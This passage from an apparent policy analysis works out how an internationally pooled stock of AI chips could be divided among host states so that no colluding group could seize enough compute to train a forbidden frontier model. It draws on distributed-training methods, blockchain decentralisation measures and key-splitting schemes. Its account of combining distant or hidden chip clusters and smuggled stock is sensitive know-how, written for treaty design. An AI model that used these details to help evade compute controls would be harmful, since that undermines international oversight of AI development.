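Seizers could also take an existing model and train it further. Most training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for doing tasks well. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so the later gains came without better pretraining. The amount of compute used for the extra training is not public. If a similar improvement took 10²⁴ FLOP, 130 chips could finish it in 90 days and 1,650 in a week.

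An agreement has to guard against whichever route needs the fewest chips. If the pool contains models that are already dangerous when many copies run at once, calculating B from the chips needed for a new training run will make the placement look safer than it is.

### Combining chips in different countries

Adding up the chips of several hosts assumes that they can work together as well as if they were in one building. The hosts could achieve this by moving the chips to a single site. The site would need racks, network equipment, and enough spare power and cooling, about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the response time is t days and moving and installing the chips takes m days, the chips can work for only t − m days. With a 90-day response time and a 30-day move, 20,000 relocated chips do as much work as about 13,300 chips running for the full 90 days. With a response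 time of a few weeks, they may do no work. Convoys of chips would also be easy to spot, and the finished site would be a single target.

The states could instead leave the chips where they are and train over long distances. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters. The groups average their gradients, apply the result so that all copies stay identical, and repeat this many thousands of times. Each exchange can involve as many numbers as the model has parameters, so data centres use links of 400 gigabits a second or more.

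Researchers have found several ways to reduce this traffic, which Rahman traces from 2019 to 2026. A method called local SGD lets each copy train by itself for H steps before the groups average their parameters. With H at 50, they communicate a fiftieth as often. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same model.
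2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps.
3. Each site works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point. This combined change is called a pseudo-gradient.
4. The sites exchange and average their pseudo-gradients, update the shared model and begin another round.

In the original DiLoCo, sites had to wait while the update travelled. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, also lets sites finish at different times. It combines the results once enough sites have sent theirs, gives more weight to sites that have done more work, and tolerates failures and different types of chip. That would suit a coalition whose members own different hardware and might lose a site to sabotage.

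Compression reduces the traffic further. Covenant-72B, a model trained in this way, used updates compressed 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, and its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. At two bytes per parameter, the update for a 200-billion-parameter model is 400 gigabytes. Compressed 150-fold, it is under 3 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second link can carry in about 21 seconds. Governments can easily obtain much faster links.

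### What distance costs

The main loss occurs because the copies diverge. Each site learns from different data, and the average of their separate improvements is usually worse than what they would have reached by staying synchronized. In Rahman's model, averaging the results of separate sites reduces useful compute by 10 to 85%, compared with about 2 to 10% for waiting many steps between exchanges and about 1% for compression. The loss from averaging grows with the number of sites and shrinks as the model being trained gets larger.

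Rahman simulated small sites, most with 16 chips each, joined by consumer-grade internet connections. The model size varies between these results, so they show the general pattern only:

| Number of sites | Connection speed | Share of compute that remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 megabits per second | 80% |
| 7 | 100 megabits per second | 60% |
| 34 | 100 megabits per second | 37% |
| 23 | 300 megabits per second | 54% |
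| 16 | 1,000 megabits per second | 82% |

These losses do not apply directly to a few large data centres. Big sites have enough memory for large models, and with fast fibre they could exchange updates often enough to prevent much of the drift. Rahman also cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it technically feasible to train across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. But large sites finish each step sooner, so they must send updates more often to limit drift to the same degree.

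There is little evidence at the relevant scale. Rahman based the main estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. A few hosts with one big site each would stay within the tested number of copies, but a frontier model would be far larger than the models tested. Covenant-72B, the largest published DiLoCo run, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

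Long-distance training also gives other states a new target if the traffic runs through undersea cables. They might be more willing to cut a cable than to bomb a data centre. But neighbouring hosts could keep their traffic on land, and a site that lost its connection could continue training alone for a while.

### A discount for coalitions

A simple way to include these losses is to multiply the coalition's chips by a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1:

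effective chips = d × total chips held by the coalition

The coalition succeeds if its effective chips reach B. With d at 0.8 and B at 60,000, it needs 75,000 actual chips. Xenia and Ystad still succeed, since their 80,000 chips do the work of 64,000. Xenia and Zembla no longer do, because their 65,000 chips count as only 52,000. (This treats each host as having one large site. A host with scattered sites would lose some efficiency even without partners.)

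A partner can be too small to be worth connecting, because the loss from linking the sites outweighs the chips it adds. Xenia has 45,000 chips, and with a discount of 0.8 it gains from training with another host only if that host adds more than 11,250.

For running copies of an existing model, d would be close to 1, because copies in different countries can work on separate tasks and exchange text or files, which takes little bandwidth. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between running copies and pretraining, and Rahman considers it easier to spread over distant sites than pretraining.

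Even for pretraining, the discount offers little lasting protection. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, about six weeks of progress would cancel out a discount of 0.8, and better methods of distributed training would shrink the discount. A cautious planner would therefore set d to 1 and count every chip a coalition holds at full value.

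## How many hosts must collude

If every seized chip counts at full value, a group of hosts can break out once its holdings add up to B. Assuming for now that any hosts might collude, the coalition threshold, k, is the number of hosts whose holdings must be added, from largest to smallest, for the total to reach B. No smaller group can succeed, because no group has more chips than the same number of top holders.

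Suppose the pool, T, is one million H100-equivalents and the breakout scale, B, is 165,000, which is enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a week. If the three largest of several dozen hosts have 80,000, 60,000 and 40,000 chips, the top two have 140,000 together, which is less than B, and all three have 180,000, which is more. At least three hosts must therefore collude, so k is three.

### The same count for blockchains

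People who study cryptocurrencies have used this rule for years. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies without a central authority, and its users want to know how many participants would have to conspire to take it over. In 2017, Srinivasan and Lee proposed in *Quantifying Decentralization* to count the fewest participants who together have 51% of the capacity. They called this number the Nakamoto coefficient and added a modified version for systems with other thresholds. For the pool of chips, the threshold is B ÷ T, or 16.5%.

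*How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (Halataei, 2026) makes a similar count for 15 networks. On most of them, participants deposit money and sign transactions with secret keys, and a signature counts in proportion to the money behind it. The Cosmos Hub network has 180 keys, but three carry more than a third of the vote. TRON has only 27 keys, but their votes are equal, so passing a third takes ten. An even division protects a network better than a large number of participants. The biggest key on the Cosmos Hub has 19% of the vote. If 180 states shared the pool as unevenly, one would have 190,000 chips and could break out alone.

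Halataei counts keys instead of organisations because a quantum computer would have to break the keys one at a time. The choice of unit can greatly change the count. Since 2025, operators on the Ethereum network have been merging their deposits under fewer keys, which has cut the number of keys that carry a third of the vote from about 465,000 to 7,682, although the operators are the same. For chips, k counts governments, because a government can seize every site in its country with one order. Merging a country's data centres therefore doesn't change k.

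Srinivasan and Lee also divided a blockchain into essential parts and used the lowest coefficient of any part, since an attacker needs to control only one. A pool of chips needs similar treatment, because B differs between routes to breakout. If the seizers needed only 100,000 copies of an existing model, 5,000 chips might be enough, and a host with 80,000 could act alone. The figure of 165,000 applies only if a new training run is the easiest route.

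A blockchain's threshold is a share of the total, so its coefficient stays the same if everyone's holdings double. B, however, is a number of chips, so if the pool doubles while B stays at 165,000, seizers need only 8.25% of the pool, and k can fall even though every host's share is unchanged.

### Equal shares

For a given number of hosts, equal shares give the best protection against collusion by any of them. Any other division gives the largest few hosts more than their proportional part. If n hosts have T ÷ n chips each, then a coalition of k − 1 hosts falls short of B only if

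n > (k − 1) × T ÷ B

In the example, T ÷ B is about 6.06, so seven hosts are enough to prevent any one from breaking out alone, 13 to prevent any pair, and 19 to prevent any three. With 13 hosts, each has about 76,900 chips and a pair has 153,800. With 12, a pair has 166,700, which is just enough to break out.

Even with 13 hosts, the margin is small. If one host had 100,000 chips and the other 12 had 75,000 each, the largest host and any one other host would together have 175,000. No host could safely hold more than about 89,000 chips.

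The example also assumes that other states stop the seizers within a week. If stopping them took 90 days, B would be 12,900, and it would take 156 hosts to be safe against any two of them colluding.

Better algorithms quickly increase the number of equal hosts the pool would need. This table shows that number if B fell sixfold each year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues.

| | B | Safe against any one host | Safe against any pair | Safe against any three |
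|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 165,000 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| After 1 year | 27,500 | 37 | 73 | 110 |
| After 2 years | 4,600 | 219 | 437 | 655 |

The United Nations has 193 member states, so after two years the pool could not be safe even against a single host.

Slower efficiency gains would reduce the number of hosts needed, but only for a while. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put them at roughly two- to sixfold a year. At the low end, protecting against collusion by any two hosts would take 25 hosts after a year instead of 73. Ho and colleagues checked their estimate by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, which would require 122 hosts. They considered this check quite unreliable because they had so few models to compare.

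The pool might also grow. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips, which would be tracked and placed in monitored facilities. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the pool grew at that rate while B fell sixfold, T ÷ B would rise 15-fold in a year, and protecting against collusion by any two hosts would require 182 hosts.

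Adding 60 host states in a year is hardly realistic. The parties could instead shrink the pool of chips. To stay safe after a year against collusion between any two of the original 13 hosts, they would have to destroy or reliably disable more than four fifths of the pool, leaving fewer than 179,000 chips.

### From a count to a list

The count treats all coalitions of the same size alike, so it overstates the risk of collusion among hosts that are bitter enemies and understates it among hosts that take orders from the same government. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) makes the second criticism of the Nakamoto coefficient, which measures how much each participant has but leaves out the dependencies between them.

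In Bitcoin, for example, most people who run mining machines join groups whose operators decide which transactions go into the next block of the ledger. According to b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), several smaller groups seem to relay work from a large one, AntPool, under their own names. b10c infers this from the very similar drafts of new blocks that the groups send out. Going by the names on the blocks, the two largest groups had about half of all mining power in April 2025. When b10c counted AntPool and its apparent followers as one group, the top two had controlled 60 to 70% over the previous two years.

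Hidden ties of this kind can make the true threshold lower than the count, but never higher. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) found a coefficient of two for the votes that decide a cryptocurrency's rules, and treated it as an upper bound because real control was more concentrated than recorded balances showed. Similarly, a patron government that can direct three of 13 chip hosts could on its own defeat a placement that is safe against any two hosts.

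A planner can deal with both problems by listing the feasible coalitions, the sets of hosts that could realistically act together. Drawing up the list takes political judgement. The list can omit any coalition contained in a larger one, because a placement that is safe against the larger group is safe against any part of it. A host that belongs to no larger coalition must be listed on its own.

### Finding the safest placement

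Once the list exists, finding the best placement is a standard mathematical problem. Let z be the number of chips held by the best-supplied coalition on the list. The planner wants to choose every host's holding so as to

- make z as small as possible,
- while the holdings add up to T,
- no feasible coalition has more than z chips, and
- no holding is negative.

This is a linear programme, a problem in which the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Ordinary software can solve one with thousands of coalitions. If the smallest possible z is below B, the resulting placement is safe against every coalition on the list. Otherwise, no placement of that pool among those hosts is safe against all of them.

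A second way to reach the same answer shows why some lists are hopeless. It gives each feasible coalition a weight of zero or more, so that the weights of each host's coalitions add up to at least one. The covering number is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. If no hosts can collude, each host is its own coalition and needs a weight of one, so the covering number equals the number of hosts. If all of them can collude, a single coalition with a weight of one covers every host, so the covering number is one.

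Now suppose that a placement is safe, so every feasible coalition has fewer than B chips. Multiply each coalition's chips by its weight and add up the results. Because every host is in coalitions with a total weight of at least one, this sum includes each chip at least once, so it is at least T. But it is also less than B times the total weight. Therefore T is less than B times the covering number, or

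covering number > T ÷ B

This proves that a safe placement requires a covering number above T ÷ B. The converse follows from linear programming duality, under which every linear programme has a partner with the same optimum. In the partner programme here, each host has a quota, the quotas in any feasible coalition add up to at most one, and the total of all quotas is as large as possible. This largest total equals the covering number. If the planner divides the pool in proportion to these quotas, no coalition has more than T ÷ covering number chips. A safe placement therefore exists exactly when the covering number exceeds T ÷ B.

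Yao, Liu and Kang (2020) used the same pair of programmes for a different purpose in *The Capacity of Private Information Retrieval Under Arbitrary Collusion Patterns*. A user wants to fetch a record from several databases with identical contents without revealing which record it is, but some of the databases may share what they see. The user has to divide the request so that no colluding group sees too much of it. Yao, Liu and Kang proved that the pattern of collusion affects the efficiency of the best method only through the programme's optimal value, which they described as the effective number of databases.

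Similarly, the covering number for chips is the number of fully independent hosts that would give the same protection. In the example, the pool needs the equivalent of more than 6.06 independent hosts, however many states are involved.

If any k − 1 hosts may collude, the covering number is n ÷ (k − 1) and the condition reduces to the formula for equal shares, so setting a number of colluding hosts is a special case of listing which groups may collude.

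The planner can also give each coalition its own value of B, since the response time depends on which hosts seize the compute. The largest safe pool is then just under the lowest total that any cover can have when each coalition's weight is multiplied by its own B.

### Five hosts in a ring

If five hosts are arranged in a circle and only neighbours might collude, the feasible coalitions are the five neighbouring pairs. Each host belongs to two pairs, so giving each pair a weight of one half covers every host. The weights add up to 2.5, which is the covering number.

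A pool of a million chips is far too big for these hosts. Adding up the holdings of the five pairs counts every chip twice, giving two million, so the pairs average 400,000 chips and at least one must hold that many or more. Equal shares of 200,000 keep the largest pair as small as possible, but each host could then break out alone. With B at 165,000, the ring can safely hold just under 2.5 × 165,000, or 412,500 chips.

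Ruling out collusion between hosts that aren't neighbours doesn't improve safety, because the covering number is 2.5 whether only the five neighbouring pairs might collude or any of the ten possible pairs might. The same is true of a larger ring, where safety for the full million still takes 13 hosts, although only 13 of their 78 possible pairs are feasible. Diplomatic hostility between many of the hosts therefore doesn't help if each of them still has two potential partners.

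If a patron directs hosts 1, 2 and 3 in the ring of five, they can act as a group. A weight of one on this group and one on the pair of hosts 4 and 5 covers all five hosts, and the covering number falls to 2. The largest safe pool shrinks from just under 412,500 chips to just under 330,000. The planner's best option is then to place half the pool with the patron's three hosts and half with the other two.

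In the ring of 13, the same kind of patron lowers the covering number from 6.5 to 6, just below the 6.06 required. Even the best placement of a million chips would then leave some coalition with about 166,700, enough to break out. A fourteenth host would raise the covering number to 7 and make the pool safe again.

The patron might also persuade a neighbour of its group to join. The three hosts would then act like a single member of the ring, so 13 hosts would offer no more protection than 11, and the planner would need 15. In the ring of five, the covering number would drop to 1.5.

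### Which hosts should hold more

Equal shares of chips are best when any hosts might collude, but not when some hosts have more potential partners than others. A chip placed with a host adds to the holdings of every coalition that host might join, so hosts with few potential partners should usually get more chips.

An example with five members from Yao and colleagues shows the effect. Members 1, 2 and 3 may collude as a group. Member 4 may collude with any one of those three, and member 5 with nobody. Applied to a million chips, their solution looks like this:

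| | Equal shares | Best placement |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts 1, 2 and 3, each | 200,000 | 125,000 |
| Host 4 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Host 5 | 200,000 | 375,000 |
| Largest holding of any feasible coalition | 600,000 | 375,000 |

The number of coalitions a host belongs to is only a rough guide to how many chips it gets, because the size of those coalitions also matters. Host 4 is in three coalitions and host 1 is in two, but host 4 gets twice as many chips. Each of host 4's coalitions has only one other member, whereas one of host 1's includes both host 2 and host 3.

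Sometimes the best allocation gives some members nothing. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, the best solution leaves out members 3, 4 and 5 because they may combine with each other and with either of the first two in so many ways. Members 1 and 2 never collude with each other, so each takes half. With a million chips, the largest coalition would then hold 500,000, compared with 600,000 under equal shares. Inviting a state to host chips as a diplomatic favour could therefore make a pool less safe if that state has close ties to many of the others.

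A shortcut is to look for a set of hosts in which no two belong to the same feasible coalition, because the covering number is at least the size of that set. Seven such hosts, with about 143,000 chips each, would be enough for the million-chip pool, whatever the other countries did.

A tailored placement is dangerous if the list is wrong. Suppose the planner used the best placement in the table, and hosts 4 and 5 then turned out to be willing partners. Together they would have 625,000 chips. Under equal shares, they would have had 400,000, and even the largest coalition would have had only 600,000. If the planner had listed the pair from the start, the covering number would have been 2 instead of about 2.67, and the largest safe pool would have been 330,000 chips instead of 440,000.

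A sensible compromise is to include doubtful coalitions on the list and cap each host's share. The cap is one more constraint in the linear programme. It would make the placement somewhat worse against the listed coalitions but reduce the losses if the list turned out to be wrong.

### Two blocs

Suppose every host belongs to one of two blocs, and the members of each bloc could act together. Giving each bloc a weight of one covers all the hosts, so the covering number is at most 2, and no placement is safe once the pool reaches 2B.

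If every host country belongs to one of two blocs, one bloc has at least half of the chips however the planner divides them. With a million chips, that is at least 500,000, three times what a breakout requires. Spreading the chips over 130 countries instead of 13 makes no difference. To be safe, the pool would have to contain fewer than 330,000 chips.

A pool of fewer than 165,000 chips is safe wherever its chips are located, because even all the hosts together could not break out. In a world of two blocs, placement therefore matters only for pools between B and 2B. If B halves every 4.6 months, as it does with sixfold yearly progress, a pool that starts just above B will exceed 2B within 4.6 months. Adding chips to the pool would shorten that time.

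Smaller alliances across the blocs change little. In a seven-member example from Yao and colleagues, members 1, 2, 3 and 6 form one large group and members 4, 5, 6 and 7 form another. Three pairs, each with one member from each group, could also collude, but the covering number is 2 with or without them. The best solution places no chips with member 6, which is in both groups, because a chip there would be available to either one.

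More independent groups would allow a larger safe pool. Three blocs that would never combine could safely share just under 3B, or 495,000 chips. A pool of a million chips would need seven such groups. These could be two blocs and five neutral hosts, provided that each neutral host would refuse to join either bloc or any other neutral host. Each bloc and each neutral host would then have about 143,000 chips.

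Neutrality has to be firm for this to work. If either bloc could win over any one neutral host, but the neutrals still wouldn't collude with each other, five neutrals would give a covering number of only 5, and the pool would need seven neutrals. The best placement would then put all the chips in the neutral countries. If the United States and China led the two blocs, it would be a lot to ask them to send abroad every chip they contributed.

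### Chips outside the pool

So far, the seizers have had only the chips in the pool. Members of a coalition may have others, which they could add to the seized ones. A coalition then succeeds once its pooled and outside chips together reach B, so the amount of the pool it can safely hold is B minus its outside chips. If each host has h outside chips, the formula for equal shares becomes

n > (k − 1) × T ÷ (B − (k − 1) × h)

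For a pool of a million chips, safety against any pair then requires the following number of hosts:

| Outside chips per host | B = 165,000 | B = 27,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 73 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 267 |
| 30,000 | 20 | impossible |

If each host had 10,000 outside chips, they would hardly matter today, but after one year of sixfold progress they would raise the required number of hosts above the number of countries in the world. If each had 30,000, two colluding hosts would have 60,000 chips before seizing any.

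Hidden stocks of this size are plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Each cluster would need about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres can supply, and distributed training could combine several clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

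*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but would be slow and expensive to build and could be detected during construction. According to the paper, other ways of evading a treaty would be much easier. Two hosts with one such site would need only 65,000 chips from the pool.

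The draft agreement allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents to remain unmonitored, and 625 clusters of that size would contain 10,000 H100-equivalents. The draft forbids combining them, but a government that had just seized a data centre would have little reason to obey that rule. Tracking down hundreds of small owners would take time, however, and if the response came within a week, many of the chips would arrive too late.

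Smuggling suggests how large an unrecorded stock of chips could become. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines indictments and news reports about chips that went missing from legal trade with reporting on the black market inside China. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has detected.

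These chips escaped the American authorities. The Chinese government may know where many of them are and might declare them under an agreement, but other states would have no complete sales records to check the declaration against. If only a quarter of the median estimate stayed undeclared, China would have 165,000 hidden chips, enough to reach B without seizing anything. The placement of the pool would then not protect against China or any coalition that included it.

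In the two-bloc case, the pool plus both blocs' outside chips must total less than 2B. If each bloc had 50,000 outside chips, the largest safe pool would fall from just under 330,000 chips to just under 230,000. In general, each outside chip reduces the largest safe pool by at least one chip. If a state could join either bloc, each chip it kept outside the pool would reduce the largest safe pool by two.

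The list of feasible coalitions also has to include partners that host none of the pool, because they can contribute outside chips. A patron might have 100,000 chips in its own military data centres, which an agreement might exempt. The hosts it directs would then need only 65,000 chips from the pool.

Hidden chips can contribute more to a forbidden project than the same number of seized chips, because they can start work before the seizure. Suppose a host runs the project on 10,000 hidden chips for 30 days, then seizes its share of the pool and transfers the half-finished model to the larger group of chips. If other states respond within a week of the seizure, the hidden chips will have worked for 37 days and the seized ones for 7. The hidden chips will then have done as much work as about 53,000 seized chips. If every host did this, the pool would have to be spread across 34 hosts instead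 of 14 to be safe against any two colluding.

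## Keys split among several holders, and what carries over to chips

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In a k-of-n scheme, n people each hold a share of a secret. Any k of them can recover it together, while fewer than k learn nothing. The number k corresponds to the coalition threshold for chips, but a secret is much easier to protect than a pool of chips.

### Shamir's scheme

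*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. They would need that many locks because there are 462 possible groups of five, and each group must be kept out by a separate lock that none of its members can open.

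Shamir used arithmetic instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To make a 2-of-3 scheme, a dealer draws a random line that starts at the secret and gives each of the three holders a different point on it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer counts in remainders after division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and works out the shares:

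- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 2 × 3 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, which becomes 5.

Holders 1 and 2 can find the slope by subtracting their shares, which gives 2 − 10 = −8, which becomes 3. Subtracting that slope from holder 1's share of 10 gives the secret, 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10, so the secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, or 8 with a slope of 2. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so holder 1 learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power.

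For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola when k is three. Real schemes also use a prime far larger than 11.

Shamir recommended setting n to 2k − 1, as in a 3-of-5 scheme. The owner can then lose two shares and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about it. He thought such schemes suited groups whose members distrust each other but have to cooperate. Giving every member a veto might paralyse the group, so he suggested choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block action.

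Some holders can also get more shares than others. In Shamir's example, any three of a company's executives can sign a cheque. A vice-president, with two shares, needs only one colleague, and the president, with three, can sign alone.

### Listing the groups

An access structure is a list of the groups allowed to recover a secret. It can be any list, as long as adding a member to an allowed group leaves the group allowed.

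The padlock method works for every such list, and numbers can replace the padlocks. The dealer lists the largest groups that must not recover the secret and picks a number for each. The numbers are random except the last, which the dealer chooses so that they all add up to the secret. The dealer then gives each number to everyone outside its group. A forbidden group therefore lacks at least one number, and any group that does not fit inside a forbidden one has them all.

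The planner's list of feasible coalitions can serve as the list of forbidden groups. In the ring of five hosts, where only neighbours might collude, the dealer needs five numbers, one for each neighbouring pair. Each host gets the three numbers for the pairs it does not belong to. Hosts 1 and 3 can then recover the secret together, but hosts 1 and 2 cannot, because neither holds the number for their pair.

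This method can protect a secret against any list of feasible coalitions, as long as no coalition includes every holder. Chips are harder to protect because their computing power adds up. The covering number limits how many chips the ring can safely hold, however the planner divides them.

Keys and chips differ most when there are two blocs. A dealer can require the consent of both blocs by splitting the secret twice. For example, the secret 7 is split into 4 + 3, then three states in one bloc get a 2-of-3 split of the 4, and three states in the other get a 2-of-3 split of the 3. Recovery then takes two states from each bloc. An ordinary 4-of-6 scheme would be weaker, since a united bloc would need only one defector from the other side. The groups could also be continents or legal jurisdictions. With chips, two united blocs defeat every placement once the pool reaches 2B.

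### The internet's root key

A split key already protects part of the internet. The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered a DNS answer, and the chain of signatures begins with a single key, the root key-signing key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages this key. Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates IANA.

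IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out the rules for using the key. Staff keep it inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. Each of the two facilities has its own seven crypto officers. Activating a device requires seven people in four roles: three of the facility's crypto officers, an administrator and a witness to enter the safe room, and two controllers to open the safes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers to come from outside Public Technical Identifiers, ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the directory.

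A separate scheme protects IANA's encrypted backups of the root key. Any five of the seven recovery key share holders can rebuild the storage key that decrypts the backups. They keep their shares on smart cards in different parts of the world.

IANA puts the chance of a colluding group in any of these combinations at below one in a million if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. The 2020 edition of its practice statement gave the same odds and two thresholds.

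It is possible to check the claim for the backups. If each share holder is dishonest with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others, the chance that at least five of the seven are dishonest is

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006

This is about six in a million, so the share holders alone do not meet IANA's standard. But dishonest share holders would also need the encrypted copies, which they could reach only with an administrator, a witness and one of two safe controllers. The chance that at least one of the two controllers is dishonest is 9.75%, and including that factor alone lowers the total to about 0.6 in a million.

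The 3-of-7 scheme depends even more on the other roles. The chance of at least three dishonest officers among seven is about 1 in 266. If each facility has one administrator, one witness and two people for each controller's job, the chance that a complete group is dishonest falls to about 1 in 11 million. IANA's arithmetic is correct given its assumptions.

### The independence assumption

The most doubtful assumption is that each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that a patron directs five of the seven share holders, and that the patron has the same 5% chance of being dishonest. Whenever the patron is dishonest, all five are, so the chance of collusion is 1 in 20, more than 8,000 times the original figure.

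A patron that directs only some of the holders also does a lot of damage. In this table, the patron has a 5% chance of being dishonest, and so does each holder it does not direct.

| Share holders the patron directs | Chance that at least five collude |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 166,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 17,200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,430 |
| 4 | 1 in 140 |
| 5 | 1 in 20 |

Adding holders makes collusion less likely only if the patron cannot direct them too. With 13 independent holders and a threshold of nine, the chance of collusion would be about one in a billion. If one patron directed nine of them, the chance would still be 1 in 20.

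Holders can also fail together without a patron. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which each holder has a 50% chance of turning dishonest, and that everyone stays honest otherwise. Each holder's overall chance of dishonesty is still 5%, but the chance that at least five collude is now about 1 in 44. Chip hosts could face a crisis like this if news of an AI breakthrough tempted all of them at once.

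Governments are less likely than private individuals to act independently of one another, because they have allies, creditors and common enemies. Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability that a given government will break an agreement decades from now, either. So the one-in-a-million figure does not carry over well to a pool of chips, even though the multiplication is correct. A list of feasible coalitions avoids this false precision because it assigns no probabilities.

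IANA tries to choose its holders from a range of countries. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists one share holder each from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago, and two from the United States. These are countries of citizenship, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, and the holders serve as members of the internet community rather than as delegates of their governments. If governments could direct their citizens anyway, the United States would direct two holders and need three more. It has security ties with New Zealand, the Czech Republic and Denmark.

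IANA (2026) reported that the root key system had passed its sixteenth audit in a row without exceptions. This is good evidence that staff follow the procedures in ordinary years, but it cannot show how the key holders would behave if a government put pressure on several of them.

### Two buildings in one country

The crypto officers come from even more places than the share holders, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Iceland, but both buildings where they use the key are in the United States. Foley, who manages IANA's cryptographic keys, scheduled the February 2026 signing ceremony for El Segundo, California (Foley, 2025), and later announced that the next one was due in April at Culpeper, Virginia.

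ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) required Public Technical Identifiers to be American-owned and to keep its primary operations and systems in the United States. It also called for at least two sites far apart, both within the country. This arrangement protects against an earthquake in California much better than it protects against a decision by the US government.

Choosing officers from different countries mainly guards against insiders secretly misusing the key. An officer from Chile, for example, keeps the metal key to a safe deposit box, but the box and the activation card in it stay inside one of the two American facilities. If the US government closed both facilities, foreign officers could not activate the devices. The share holders could not help either, because the encrypted copies they would need are stored in the same two places.

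Even if the government held the buildings, the recovery shares would still be scattered, and the devices are designed to resist tampering. The government could at least stop others from using the split key. Control of territory has worse consequences for ordinary chips, because it gives the host the computing power itself.

Michaelson (2025), one of the crypto officers for the Virginia facility, asked ICANN for a public review of locations outside the United States and suggested Geneva or Singapore. He was concerned that people around the world had been expected to accept a choice made 15 years earlier, under different circumstances. He had no complaint about the staff. According to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), the review team considered the request out of scope and said it would refer the matter to ICANN's board.

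In 2008, before the system started, the US government had considered dividing the key more thoroughly. One option, sketched in *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have given pieces of the key to two or more separate organisations. These organisations could in principle have been in different countries, each with its own building, and that arrangement would be closer to a pool of chips with several hosts.

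### Where chips differ from shares

Someone with four shares of a 5-of-7 key knows no more about the secret than someone with none, and waiting doesn't help. But a host can use chips as soon as it seizes them. In the pool of a million chips with 13 equal hosts, any two hosts would need seven and a half days to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, just over a week, so they would succeed if the other states took eight days to stop them. A single host would need 15 days, and in the meantime it could run about 1.5 million copies of an existing model.

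The threshold of a split key also stays where the dealer set it, so a key that takes five shares to rebuild will continue to take five. Engineers must still choose a key long enough to resist attack for as long as they use it, which IANA currently estimates at five years. But the number of hosts needed for a breakout falls as algorithms improve. With sixfold yearly progress, it would drop from three to two in the 13-host pool after about two weeks, and to one after about five months.

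A dealer can issue new shares when circumstances change. Shamir showed that this requires only a new random curve through the same secret, and that old shares do not combine with new ones. IANA starts planning a new split of its recovery key if holders lose more than one share. Each share fits on a smart card that its holder can carry through airport security. IANA has replaced four of the seven original share holders since 2010 and has 12 people in reserve.

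Rebalancing chips requires lorries and ships to move them and power stations to run them. To add a fourteenth equal host, the other 13 would have to send it about 71,400 chips, which would draw roughly 71 megawatts. To stay safe against collusion by any two hosts after a year of sixfold progress, they would have to send about 822,000 chips to 60 new hosts. The parties would probably need still more data centres by the time the last of those opened.

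Chips have one advantage over key shares, because nobody can copy them. Inspectors can count chips as they leave a building, but a holder who hands in an old share might have kept a copy. If five holders kept copies, they could still recover the old secret.

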